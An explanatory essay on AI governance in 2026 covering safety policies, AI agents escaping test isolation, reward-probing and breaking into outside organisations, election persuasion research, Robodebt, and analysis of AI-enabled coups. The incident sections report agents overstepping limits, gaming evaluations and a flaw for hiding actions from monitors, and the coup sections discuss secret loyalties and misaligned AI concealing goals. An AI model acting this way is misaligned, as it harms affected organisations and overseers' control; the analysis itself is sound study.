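Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company replaced the old structure with a promise to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports.

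There is a sensible argument for the change. If Anthropic stops and its rivals do not, they will develop the same dangerous capability a little later anyway, and they may be less careful. A pledge that a company would break under pressure is also worth little, so withdrawing it in advance is more honest.

This reasoning becomes a problem if every developer adopts it, because at most one company can have a significant lead over all the others, and in a close race none does. In early September 2026, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied on Artificial Analysis's index. If both companies had followed Anthropic's new rule, neither would have had to pause, whatever its tests had shown. The rule would bind only a company that was comfortably ahead, which would find it easiest to pause anyway.

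Anthropic needed no outsider's consent to make this change. Courts also offer little protection against such changes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a developer takes some legal risk if it breaks a public safety promise, but much less if it openly changes the promise first.

### The break-ins of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The public first learned of the attack from Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

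The research organisation METR published a *Brief independent investigation* of the agents' behaviour on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI was supposed to have kept apart had found a way to share more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scoring them. No executive had ordered the break-in and no customer had misused a product, so rules against misuse would not have prevented it.

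In June 2026, an AI agent gained access to an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites this case and a May incident at RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, as examples of what can go wrong when companies report too little. Until a government knows about a break-in, it cannot check which records the intruder saw or fix the vulnerability that let it in.

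Anthropic had its own failures. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. One of the models, Mythos 5, had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. It deserves some credit for announcing these incidents itself, but the first announcement came two weeks after Hugging Face made the subject front-page news and more than three months after the earliest test.

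According to LawAI (2026), Meta also announced a serious containment failure that summer, as did the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute is a government body, so public control does not guarantee that such accidents will be avoided. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

These figures show that outsiders often depended on the developer to tell them about incidents, and that the developer sometimes did not know about them. The figures cannot show which developer is the most careless, because a company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that does not look.

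The legal response was modest. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the FTC is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and a federal task force is studying how existing liability laws might apply to them. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has promised to enforce existing law strictly, but has warned that companies could use safety fears to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. Executive Order 14409 also directs prosecutors to prioritise people who use AI to hack. However, the main federal hacking law is aimed mostly at intentional break-ins, so it is a poor fit for a company whose agents escaped from a test. The government's need for a task force to study liability suggests that general law is less ready to deal with these cases than supporters of light regulation claim.

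### Voluntary pauses and a shelved model

The companies did hold themselves back after these incidents, at some sacrifice. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI's last pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error in September to get limited internet access. The Straits Times reported the end of that pause in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

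| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training that prepares its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Some higher-risk training, and outside tests of hacking ability | Several weeks, announced 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Late September to 1 October |

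OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do, as Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. This is the best evidence that self-regulation can work. No law required OpenAI to hold the model back, and its decision to give up a product that competitors would have had to respond to is hard to explain if companies always put sales first.

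The pauses are weaker evidence because most lasted a few weeks or less, so they do not show whether a company would stop for six months while a rival overtook it. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to start again. It resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. On 22 October, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, revealed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new flaws in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

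### Calls from inside the industry to slow down

Some of the pressure on AI companies has come from their own employees, who petitioned for a more controlled pace of development in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the petition "very important" when he visited Congress, according to a reporter's notes quoted in thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. He also said he was open to mandatory testing before release, but added that the right version "matters a lot".

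Employees can see test results that regulators and voters cannot, and they are hard to replace. If Roetzer's guess of 500 top researchers is roughly right, a few dozen resignations would seriously damage a developer. This leverage, like that of citizens over a government, will shrink as AI takes over more of the work. For now, it is probably the strongest check on an executive that does not depend on the law. But signing a letter is much easier than quitting, and an executive can praise the letter without agreeing to anything in it.

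In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic immediately committed to letting the evaluators in. Sam Altman promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

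Anthropic could admit evaluators without waiting for anyone else. It made no comparable promise to slow down alone, which fits its February policy. Ten days after the essay appeared, it launched the top-ranked Claude Opus 5.5. The launch was consistent with Amodei's position, since he had called for a coordinated slowdown and there was none. But it shows that a call for restraint changes little while every company is waiting for the others.

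AI developers who agree with their competitors to hold back products may break competition law, so they would probably need the government's permission. Even with permission, the heads of five or six companies would decide among themselves how quickly everyone else gets a technology that could transform their lives. The result might well be safer than a race, but voters would have no more say in it than they have now.

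The companies seem to accept part of this criticism. In a policy blueprint from June 2026, OpenAI wrote that decisions about frontier risks should be made by representative government, "not by private companies acting alone". But the companies disagree about how much power to hand over. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release, whereas the government could under Anthropic's proposal. Google's Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, suggested a softer approach, in which an industry-backed body under federal oversight would set standards and verify voluntary audits.

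### The White House accord

The administration chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

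Each signatory to the accord promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It must also bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of its board must make sure the company fixes any problems. The accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The signatories will meet regularly to agree on standards.

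One advantage of the accord over separate company promises is that rivals made the same commitment on the same day, so a company that spends money on audits can expect its main competitors to do the same. A company that quietly abandoned its promise would also have to explain itself to the president and five other signatories.

However, the accord leaves the final decision with the developers. If an auditor finds that a model is dangerous, the report goes to a committee of the company's own board, and the accord sets no level of danger at which the company must stop. Without a law, the president could only put informal pressure on a company that ignored its auditor, and that sort of pressure caused the trouble in June.

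By December 2026 the accord had a timetable. Officials met the six companies on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they aim to have their board committees meet to review compliance. None of these milestones limits how fast a company may develop its next model, although such a limit was the main request in both "pacing" texts.

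The "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October also has a deadline. It was given 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so its report is due at the start of February 2027, just after the companies' last deadline. The accord leaves open the possibility of making its promises law, and by then officials should at least know which companies have hired an auditor.

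## Effects of widespread AI use on elections and public administration

The White House accord covers models that could hack into a company or do worse. Most people will encounter AI in more ordinary ways, such as asking a chatbot about a candidate or having a computer assess their benefit claim. These uses can still shift power, because elections depend on how voters decide, and most people deal with the state through its junior officials.

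### How persuasive AI is in experiments

In 2024, language models seemed to write political messages about as well as people did. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues reviewed the experiments then available in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) and thought the main effect would be to make such messages cheap to produce. Messages by GPT-3, an early model, raised Americans' support for policies such as a smoking ban by only about 2 to 4%. Tailoring messages to the reader made no significant difference in any of the three studies that measured it. The reviewers suspected that conversation would work better, as it does for door-to-door canvassers.

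Much larger experiments have since supported that suspicion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to change their minds, and rated the statement again. On average, the chats moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with people who had no such conversation. GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message.

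The most effective instruction was to give people a lot of facts and evidence. Information about the individual participant added less than one point, which slightly eases the concern that AI will exploit each voter's particular weaknesses. But only 62% of the claims that a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made under this instruction were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also optimised a small open-weight model for persuasion, and it was at least as persuasive as an older version of the far larger GPT-4o. A campaign that can't get what it wants from a leading AI company could therefore probably use an open-weight model instead.

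Voters are harder to persuade about candidates than about policies, at least when they already know the candidates well. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments run during campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to the commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, more than 5,800 people took part, and each chatted with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris after talking to a model that favoured her, and Harris supporters moved just over two points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland the average shift was ten points. Roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month, according to a summary of the paper.

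None of this showed that AI could out-persuade a skilled human. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a June 2026 preprint, since revised, tested whether it could in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary members of the public by 8.2.

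The debaters then practised for eight hours against the AI that had beaten them, but still trailed it by 4.1 points. The AI normally sent about 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. The debaters drew level only when the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed. Its lead therefore seems to come mostly from the number of claims it can fit into a conversation, and might be much smaller in a televised debate or door-to-door canvassing. People were also hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false.

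Changing someone's opinion is different from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, studied 14,779 British adults, some of whom chatted with a model that asked them to sign a real petition with their name and email address. Compared with a neutral chat, this raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed the most opinions did not win the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathised. A campaign might therefore gain more by using AI to mobilise its supporters than to convert its opponents, although signing a petition takes much less effort than voting.

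| Experiment | Comparison | Effect straight after the chat | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, policies, 2025 | No persuasive chat | 9.4 points | 36–42% of the effect after one month (GPT-4o only) |
| Lin and colleagues, candidates, 2025 | Random assignment to a model favouring one candidate | About 2 to 4 points in the US, 10 in Canada and Poland | About a third after more than a month |
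| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI on policies, 2026 | Neutral chat | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, humans on policies, 2026 | Neutral chat | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero |

The last two rows count only people who answered a follow-up survey in September 2026.

### From a paid chat to a vote

The researchers paid people to take part in a political argument, which lasted about 14 minutes in the experiments with debaters. Few voters would do that unpaid. Suppose a campaign gets 5% of the electorate into such a chat on the day before an election. If each of them moves by 12.9 points, average opinion moves by about 0.6 points (12.9 × 0.05). If the chats took place ten months earlier, only 1.9 points of each person's shift would remain, and average opinion would move by about 0.1 points. These points measure agreement with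 a policy, and many people who come to favor a policy still vote as they always have. The effect could decide a very close race, but the campaign would need to reach many people shortly before the election.

The companies that run the big chatbots already reach hundreds of millions of people every week, and the conversations are sometimes about politics. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) cites a survey by an American political consultants' foundation, in which one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot. About two in five had already received election details through an AI search summary, although only 1% called AI their most credible source. Advisers now help candidates improve chatbots' answers about them.

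Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides in an election have the same models, power could go to the company that decides which positions those models will argue for. This is a bigger worry than a rival campaign's persuasive bot, because a slight slant in a popular chatbot would reach far more people, and voters might be less wary of an answer to a question they had asked. In the experiments on candidates, by contrast, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes. Anyone can ask a chatbot the same question about two candidates and compare the answers, which is some protection. But critics who found a slant under unregulated deployment could do little except complain, and the government might have ordered the slant if control were concentrated.

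### The American midterms of 2026

Spending on AI-made political adverts in the United States rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, according to Wesleyan Media Project figures reported by CNA. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Two Democrats targeted by AI-made adverts won their races. One advert showed Abdul El-Sayed, a candidate for the Senate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11", and another showed James Talarico, in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon.

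This is decent evidence that AI adverts cannot rescue a party that voters are unhappy with. The adverts may still have had some effect, since nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without them. Many polls had predicted the Democratic landslide, but some respondents had probably already seen the adverts. The adverts were one-way videos, many of them absurd, so their failure is weak evidence about conversations with AI, which work better in experiments.

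Foreign governments had little visible success either. Three groups of China-linked accounts on X drew most of their attention from their own circles, CNA reports, and nobody found signs that hackers had broken into voting systems or altered counts. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a more convincing Iranian operation, which used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. Some outlets published them, but most of the stories concerned relations between the United States and Iran and had little to do with the midterms. Other operations may still be discovered.

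AI fakes may also do harm that does not show up in election results. One communication researcher told CNA that fakes make it easier for people to dismiss real evidence, and that the bigger threat is a slow loss of trust in institutions. Chatbots are only partly useful against this. Ahmed reports that in Brennan Center tests they consistently rebutted election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. The US government scaled back its election protection teams in 2025, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta set up their own election units, so protecting elections now depends more on companies whose leaders voters cannot remove.

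Cheap persuasion also helps candidates who cannot afford a campaign staff. The American Prospect's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) predicts that AI will make the biggest difference for people challenging incumbents in safe seats. Jason Palmer, a little-known candidate who ran against Joe Biden for the Democratic nomination, relied heavily on AI avatars and won the primary in American Samoa. Voters can benefit too. A 2026 study by Luettgau and colleagues, which Hackenburg and colleagues cite, found that conversations with AI increased political knowledge as effectively as people's own internet searches. The benefit is therefore modest for people who already know how to use a search engine.

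### Making society easier for the state to read

A government has to know what is happening in a country before it can do much about it, so it registers births and demands accounts from companies. The political scientist James C. Scott called this legibility, and Bullock and colleagues apply the idea to advanced AI. AI that analyses payments, camera footage and other records in real time would let governments see far more. A tax office could trace money through a chain of shell companies in an afternoon, and a police force could just as easily list everyone who attended a protest.

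Private actors can use the same technology to hide. Bullock and colleagues expect AI to help people design financial structures too intricate for conventional analysis and create synthetic identities. People could also overload the state. A planning office that usually receives 200 objections a year might receive 200,000, all different and plausible, and be unable to tell which came from residents. The state and private actors would each keep developing better AI to defeat the other. Electronic payments have already helped suppress black markets in countries such as India, while cryptocurrencies have opened new routes for money laundering.

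A country could leave the narrow corridor in either direction, depending on whether the state or society gets ahead. But more information does not automatically make a state effective. Bullock and colleagues describe a government that used AI to find fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the tax department was slow to act because it had no clear procedure for following up.

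### When a state can punish every minor breach

Cheap monitoring allows a government to enforce existing rules more strictly and to watch activities it used to ignore. Bullock and colleagues illustrate stricter enforcement with the rolling stop, in which a driver slows down at an empty junction without fully stopping. This is illegal, but the police have discretion and usually don't penalize it. In 2022, Tesla recalled its self-driving software because its cars were making rolling stops.

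Tesla designed the feature that let its cars roll through some junctions at up to 5.6 miles per hour, although one account wrongly attributes the behaviour to human driving data. Either way, a regulator could object once and a software update would end the behaviour in nearly 54,000 cars, which no police force could do with human drivers.

Requiring self-driving cars to stop fully may well make pedestrians safer, and it is no burden to a computer. Problems arise when governments apply the same standard to people. Suppose the police catch one rolling stop in 500 and the fine is $100. Each breach then costs a driver 20 cents on average. If cameras catch every one, each breach costs $100, which is 500 times as much, although no legislator has voted for a harsher law. Legislators often set penalties assuming that most offenders will not be caught, so a state that automates enforcement should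 review its penalties at the same time.

Bullock and colleagues see a possible advantage in automated enforcement, because it would expose laws that are tolerable only when officials apply them leniently and so give legislatures a reason to rewrite them. But they also warn that perfect enforcement could prevent bad laws from being changed. Many gay people broke laws against homosexuality for decades before legislatures repealed them. If the police had been able to punish everyone who broke these laws, building a movement for repeal would have been much harder.

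Selective punishment might be even more dangerous for democracy. Once a database contains everyone's late tax filings and traffic offences, an official who wants to harm an opposition candidate can find a real offence instead of inventing one. The official's friends will have committed offences too, but nobody looks at their records. Courts could detect this only if the agency had to record why it pursued one offender and ignored another.

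### When agencies hand decisions to software

Many officials have discretion, the freedom to judge how a general rule applies to a particular case. In 2023, the American government began an inventory of its own uses of AI and listed more than 1,000. Bullock and colleagues write that most of these uses organise data, make predictions or advise a human who still decides, but they expect much more capable AI to take over most administrative decisions and officials to become supervisors.

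AI would bring real gains to public administration. An AI system can process claims at any hour, and a good one gives the same answer to two people in the same situation. Summerfield and colleagues also hoped that AI would tell citizens accurately what they are entitled to. Better AI could correct unfairness caused by crude software. The American tax office audits many people who claim a tax credit for low earners, partly because their simple returns suit an old rules-based program, and these audits fall disproportionately on Black single mothers. Bullock and colleagues argue that more capable systems could ignore minor discrepancies and handle the complicated returns of the rich.

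A human official does more than apply a rule. If a woman's housing benefit stops because her employer reported her wages twice, a clerk can phone the employer, restart the payment and explain what went wrong. A clerk who sees the same mistake in 50 files can refuse to send the letters stopping those people's benefits. Software may make the decision faster, but a supervisor who approves 400 recommendations a day will know little about any of them. It is also hard to hold anyone responsible for the software's mistakes. Bullock and colleagues note that nobody can punish an AI system as they would a person, and that a system shared by many agencies could repeat a harmful decision across all of them. Control would pass to the few people who configure the system, which would be more dangerous if one of them wanted to seize power.

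Bullock and colleagues draw on earlier research for a cautious rule that today's software should decide alone only when decisions are clear, repeatable and fairly simple. Even this rule may not prevent serious failures, because calculating a benefit debt appears to meet those conditions, and Australia's attempt to automate it went badly wrong.

### The Robodebt scheme in Australia

From 2016, the Australian government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. It compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with their annual income from the tax office. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, so if someone did not supply payslips, the system spread the annual figure evenly across the year.

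Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other six months, when she had no income. The system would assume that she had earned A$1,000 in each fortnight she claimed (A$26,000 ÷ 26 fortnights) and send her a bill. She would then have to prove that she did not owe the money, sometimes with payslips that were years old. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year, whereas the automated system could issue about that many notices in a week.

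The government had several chances to stop. Its lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way might be unlawful. In 2017, members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals began to rule against the method, and a Senate committee recommended suspending the scheme, but the government continued it. It gave way only in November 2019, after Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had seized, challenged her debt in the Federal Court with the help of a legal aid lawyer. The government conceded that the debt was invalid.

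In June 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of Australia's Federal Court approved the settlement of a class action over Robodebt. He found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The government had already agreed to refund the money, and the settlement added A$112 million in compensation. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

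The system used simple arithmetic rather than modern AI. A more capable system would probably have detected that a student's earnings were uneven, which supports the hope that better AI will treat people more fairly. But the government's lawyers had also noticed the problem, and ministers and senior officials went ahead because they wanted the savings. The flaw was easy to explain in court because the method was just dividing a year's income by 26. If an AI system had weighed hundreds of factors to produce the same debts, Amato's lawyer might have struggled to find out why she had received a bill.

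## How exclusive control of AI could end democratic rule, and the safeguards against it

The ministers behind Robodebt wanted to save money, and they gave in after a woman took them to court. A ruler who wanted to stay in office illegally would have a much stronger reason to ignore the judges, but would also need far more people to cooperate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove that need, allowing a very small group, or even one person, to seize power in an established democracy.

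### How coups succeed today

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes two kinds of coup. In a military coup, senior officers send troops to occupy important buildings and announce that the old government has fallen. In an executive coup, an elected leader packs the courts and the legislature with loyalists and removes the limits on the office one at a time. His main example of an executive coup is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for several decades but was widely seen as authoritarian by 2020.

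A military coup can succeed with few soldiers. Davidson relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers join whichever side they expect to win because they don't want to fight one another. Plotters therefore try to make it look as if the coup has already succeeded. They capture a radio station and announce that the army supports them, or they gather the top generals, tell them that everyone in the room has already agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. Davidson thinks a tenth of the army could be enough if the rest stay in barracks because each soldier believes the others have changed sides.

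Mature democracies rarely suffer military coups, because their soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Plotters who seize power also need people to keep the country running. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back. Advanced AI could help with both problems, by supplying the tenth of the army that plotters need and by replacing people who would refuse to work for the new regime.

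### Loyal workforces, secret loyalties and exclusive access

Forethought considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, hacking, strategy and other skills that help people seize power. Its first worry is a workforce of AI systems openly loyal to one leader, which could come about without any plot. For example, an army might buy robot soldiers in a hurry during a crisis. If the manufacturer trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles what they should do when the two conflict, some of them will carry out an illegal order. Davidson told AXRP that under current American law it might be completely legal to program such robots simply to follow the commander-in-chief.

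A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group against its stated purpose. Forethought considers the head of a leading AI company the person most likely to create one. The danger grows once AI systems do most of the work to build their successors, because systems with a secret loyalty could pass it on to later models, including ones that a government buys years later. Forethought concedes that the deception that researchers can train into today's models is basic and easy to discover. It also thinks it would currently be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without colleagues noticing.

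Exclusive access means that only a few people can use AI capabilities that nobody else can match. Developers already use their models internally for months before releasing them, and they have good safety reasons to hold the most dangerous ones back for longer. But a chief executive may still demand unrestricted use, or a president may do so on grounds of national security. OpenAI was probably right to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, but shelving a model leaves it in the company's possession.

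Each of these dangers makes the others worse. A president with exclusive access to the best model could use it to find out which military systems would carry out orders in a coup, while generals trying to prevent the coup would have only a weaker model.

### Where people could still refuse

The table combines several of Forethought's fictional scenarios into one path for a head of state.

| What the president does | Who could refuse today | What advanced AI would change |
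|---|---|---|
| Puts all frontier AI development under one agency, citing national security | Legislators, judges, company executives and researchers | Very little yet |
| Reserves the best model for a few aides, who use it for political strategy and legal advice | The engineers who run the model, and any aide willing to leak | AI runs the model, so fewer people know |
| Replaces civil servants with AI systems that put presidential directives first | Officials, who can resign, delay or warn the press; judges | The officials most likely to object have gone |
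| Buys robot soldiers that obey the president when orders and law conflict | Generals, procurement officers and legislators | An AI-driven arms race gives them a reason to hurry |
| Dissolves the legislature and sends the robots to hold the capital | Soldiers and police | The robots obey, and the remaining soldiers stand by |

The president does nothing plainly illegal until the last row. Someone who refused to cooperate with the first step would be objecting to an ordinary national security policy, and most people would think them paranoid. The people in a position to refuse might lose their jobs before a refusal became easy to justify.

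A company executive has no army, so an executive would seize power through the products the company sells. The company first replaces most of its engineers with AI systems that carry out any legal instruction from management. In one of Forethought's scenarios, some engineers ask for ethical limits, but management answers that limits would slow the work. The executive then tells the AI systems to make the next model secretly loyal to the executive. Today, researchers would have to carry out that instruction, and they could refuse, resign or call a journalist. Even if they complied, a colleague checking the code might notice.

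The disloyal model helps to build its successors. Company testers, outside auditors and military buyers examine these new models, and any of these people could reject them. But they may understand the technology far less well than the company does, and may depend on the company's AI to check it. Finally, the executive orders the army's machines to take the capital. Human soldiers would refuse such an order from a businessman, so this path requires an army that has already replaced many of them with machines.

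### What depends on future AI, and what 2026 can tell us

Most of the argument is about AI that does not exist. Forethought calculates that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain by 2030, one developer could run between 1 and 10 billion copies of a human-level worker. Each would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption about efficiency. The scenarios with robot armies also require machines that can completely replace a soldier or a factory worker. The paper cites an estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run and might eventually cost less than $1, but it also states that matching people at every physical task will take significant technological progress.

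The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed that AI already has some of the hacking skill a plotter would want. But nobody had ordered the AI to do this, and a plotter would also need it to obey. Forethought responds that even misaligned AI might help with a coup, hiding its own goals until it could take power for itself.

The evidence on persuasion is too weak to support the scenarios. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a president wins landslides through perfectly targeted messages, but most of the opinion change in the 2026 experiments faded within ten months.

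Exclusive access looks more realistic than it did when the paper appeared. The few partners who got GPT-5.6 before everyone else had a mild, temporary version of it. Armed forces are also using frontier models. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the reported uses of Anthropic's Claude models. These uses are far from replacing soldiers, but officers are getting used to taking advice from a few companies' models.

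### Whether rivals, factories or the law would stop a coup

Competition between AI companies could help prevent a takeover. If several companies have equally good models, one could expose another's plot or help the government defend itself. Forethought agrees that a takeover would be hard if everyone had the same capabilities, but expects the leading group to shrink because training costs keep rising, governments may merge projects, and the first company to automate AI research could pull far ahead. That company could then buy up chips, lobby for rules against its competitors or sabotage them, and hide how capable its models were. None of this had happened by September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were level on one major index, so competition is a fairly strong safeguard for now. It is much weaker against a president, who could demand access to every company's best model.

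Forethought argues that a plotter could hack or secretly control weapons the state already owns instead of building a private army. Building one would be slow, and somebody would notice the factories, materials and test ranges it needs. The plotter would not need many weapons, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups when others did not intervene. Forethought adds that a company might own a huge civilian industry of factories and general-purpose robots, which could quickly switch to making small drones.

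The first two replies are good, but they work only if armed forces deploy autonomous weapons widely. The reply about factories is the least convincing part of the paper. It assumes that AI has already automated most physical work and that the government took no precautions as it watched one company acquire this industrial base. Still, Forethought recommends that inspectors look at what a factory could make as well as what it currently makes, which would be sensible even if the danger is remote.

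A third objection is that companies already train AI to behave lawfully, so it might refuse to help with a coup. Forethought expects strong public pressure for military AI to obey the law, but gives several reasons why this safeguard might fail. Someone could remove the training, or an army could skip it during a war. The law may be unclear in the kind of crisis a coup creates, and a plotter with an excellent AI lawyer could prepare a justification that other AI systems would accept. It might also be legal to build a secret loyalty into an AI system.

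People therefore have to arrange and protect lawful behaviour. Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but thinks they would still prevent most coup attempts. Many leaders who would never plan a coup from scratch might still take an opportunity if one arose. Even the most powerful leaders have some reason to support rules that bind everyone, since none of them knows who will be in a position to seize power.

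### Model specifications that forbid help with a coup

A model specification is a developer's written statement of how its models should behave and whose instructions they should follow, and the developer trains its models to match it. A specification could therefore tell a model to refuse requests to plan an illegal seizure of power, to help anyone evade the company's security, or to insert a secret loyalty into another model.

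Applying the rule is harder than writing it. Someone who asks a model to find every security flaw in an election office's software might want to fix the flaws or exploit them. A plotter can also split a plan into many requests that each seem innocent, some of which would look like ordinary lobbying. Forethought therefore wants several independent groups to test models in a very wide range of situations, and developers to review patterns of use over time. It also wants users to be able to read the specification of any model they deal with, with sensitive parts removed if necessary.

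The developer's executives can remove this safeguard most easily. They can rewrite the specification, as Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February, or use a version of the model that never had the restrictions. Forethought suggests that companies avoid making unrestricted versions or require several people to approve their use. A government can also press a company to drop a restriction.

### AI that follows the law

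A rule that AI must follow the law would cover far more than coups. An AI system that understood the law well and had to obey it might have refused to send the Robodebt notices. But someone has to decide what the law requires when people disagree.

Suppose a president loses an election, declares an emergency and orders AI-controlled robots to close the legislature. The president's lawyers say the order is legal. A judge says it is not, and the government appeals. Forethought considers three ways for the robots to decide:

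- They could follow the intentions of whoever wrote the law or the model specification. But authors may have intentions that nobody else can see in the text, so this would give them far too much power.
- They could predict what a court or committee would decide. People would ignore a supreme court that baselessly claimed to command the army, but AI systems trained to defer to it would not, so the judges could stage a coup.
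- They could interpret the text for themselves, in which case a clever lawyer might find a loophole that no legislator had imagined.

Forethought does not choose between these options. It most firmly recommends testing models on an enormous number of strange cases and looking for principles that fail as rarely as possible.

Programming military robots to do nothing when the law is in doubt would deny the president the use of them, but it might not prevent a coup. A coup can succeed with a tenth of the army if the other nine tenths do nothing, and Davidson made the same point to AXRP about AI systems that "defer to inaction". A military mostly programmed to stand aside would help a plotter who controls the rest. Some systems or people would need a duty to protect the legislature.

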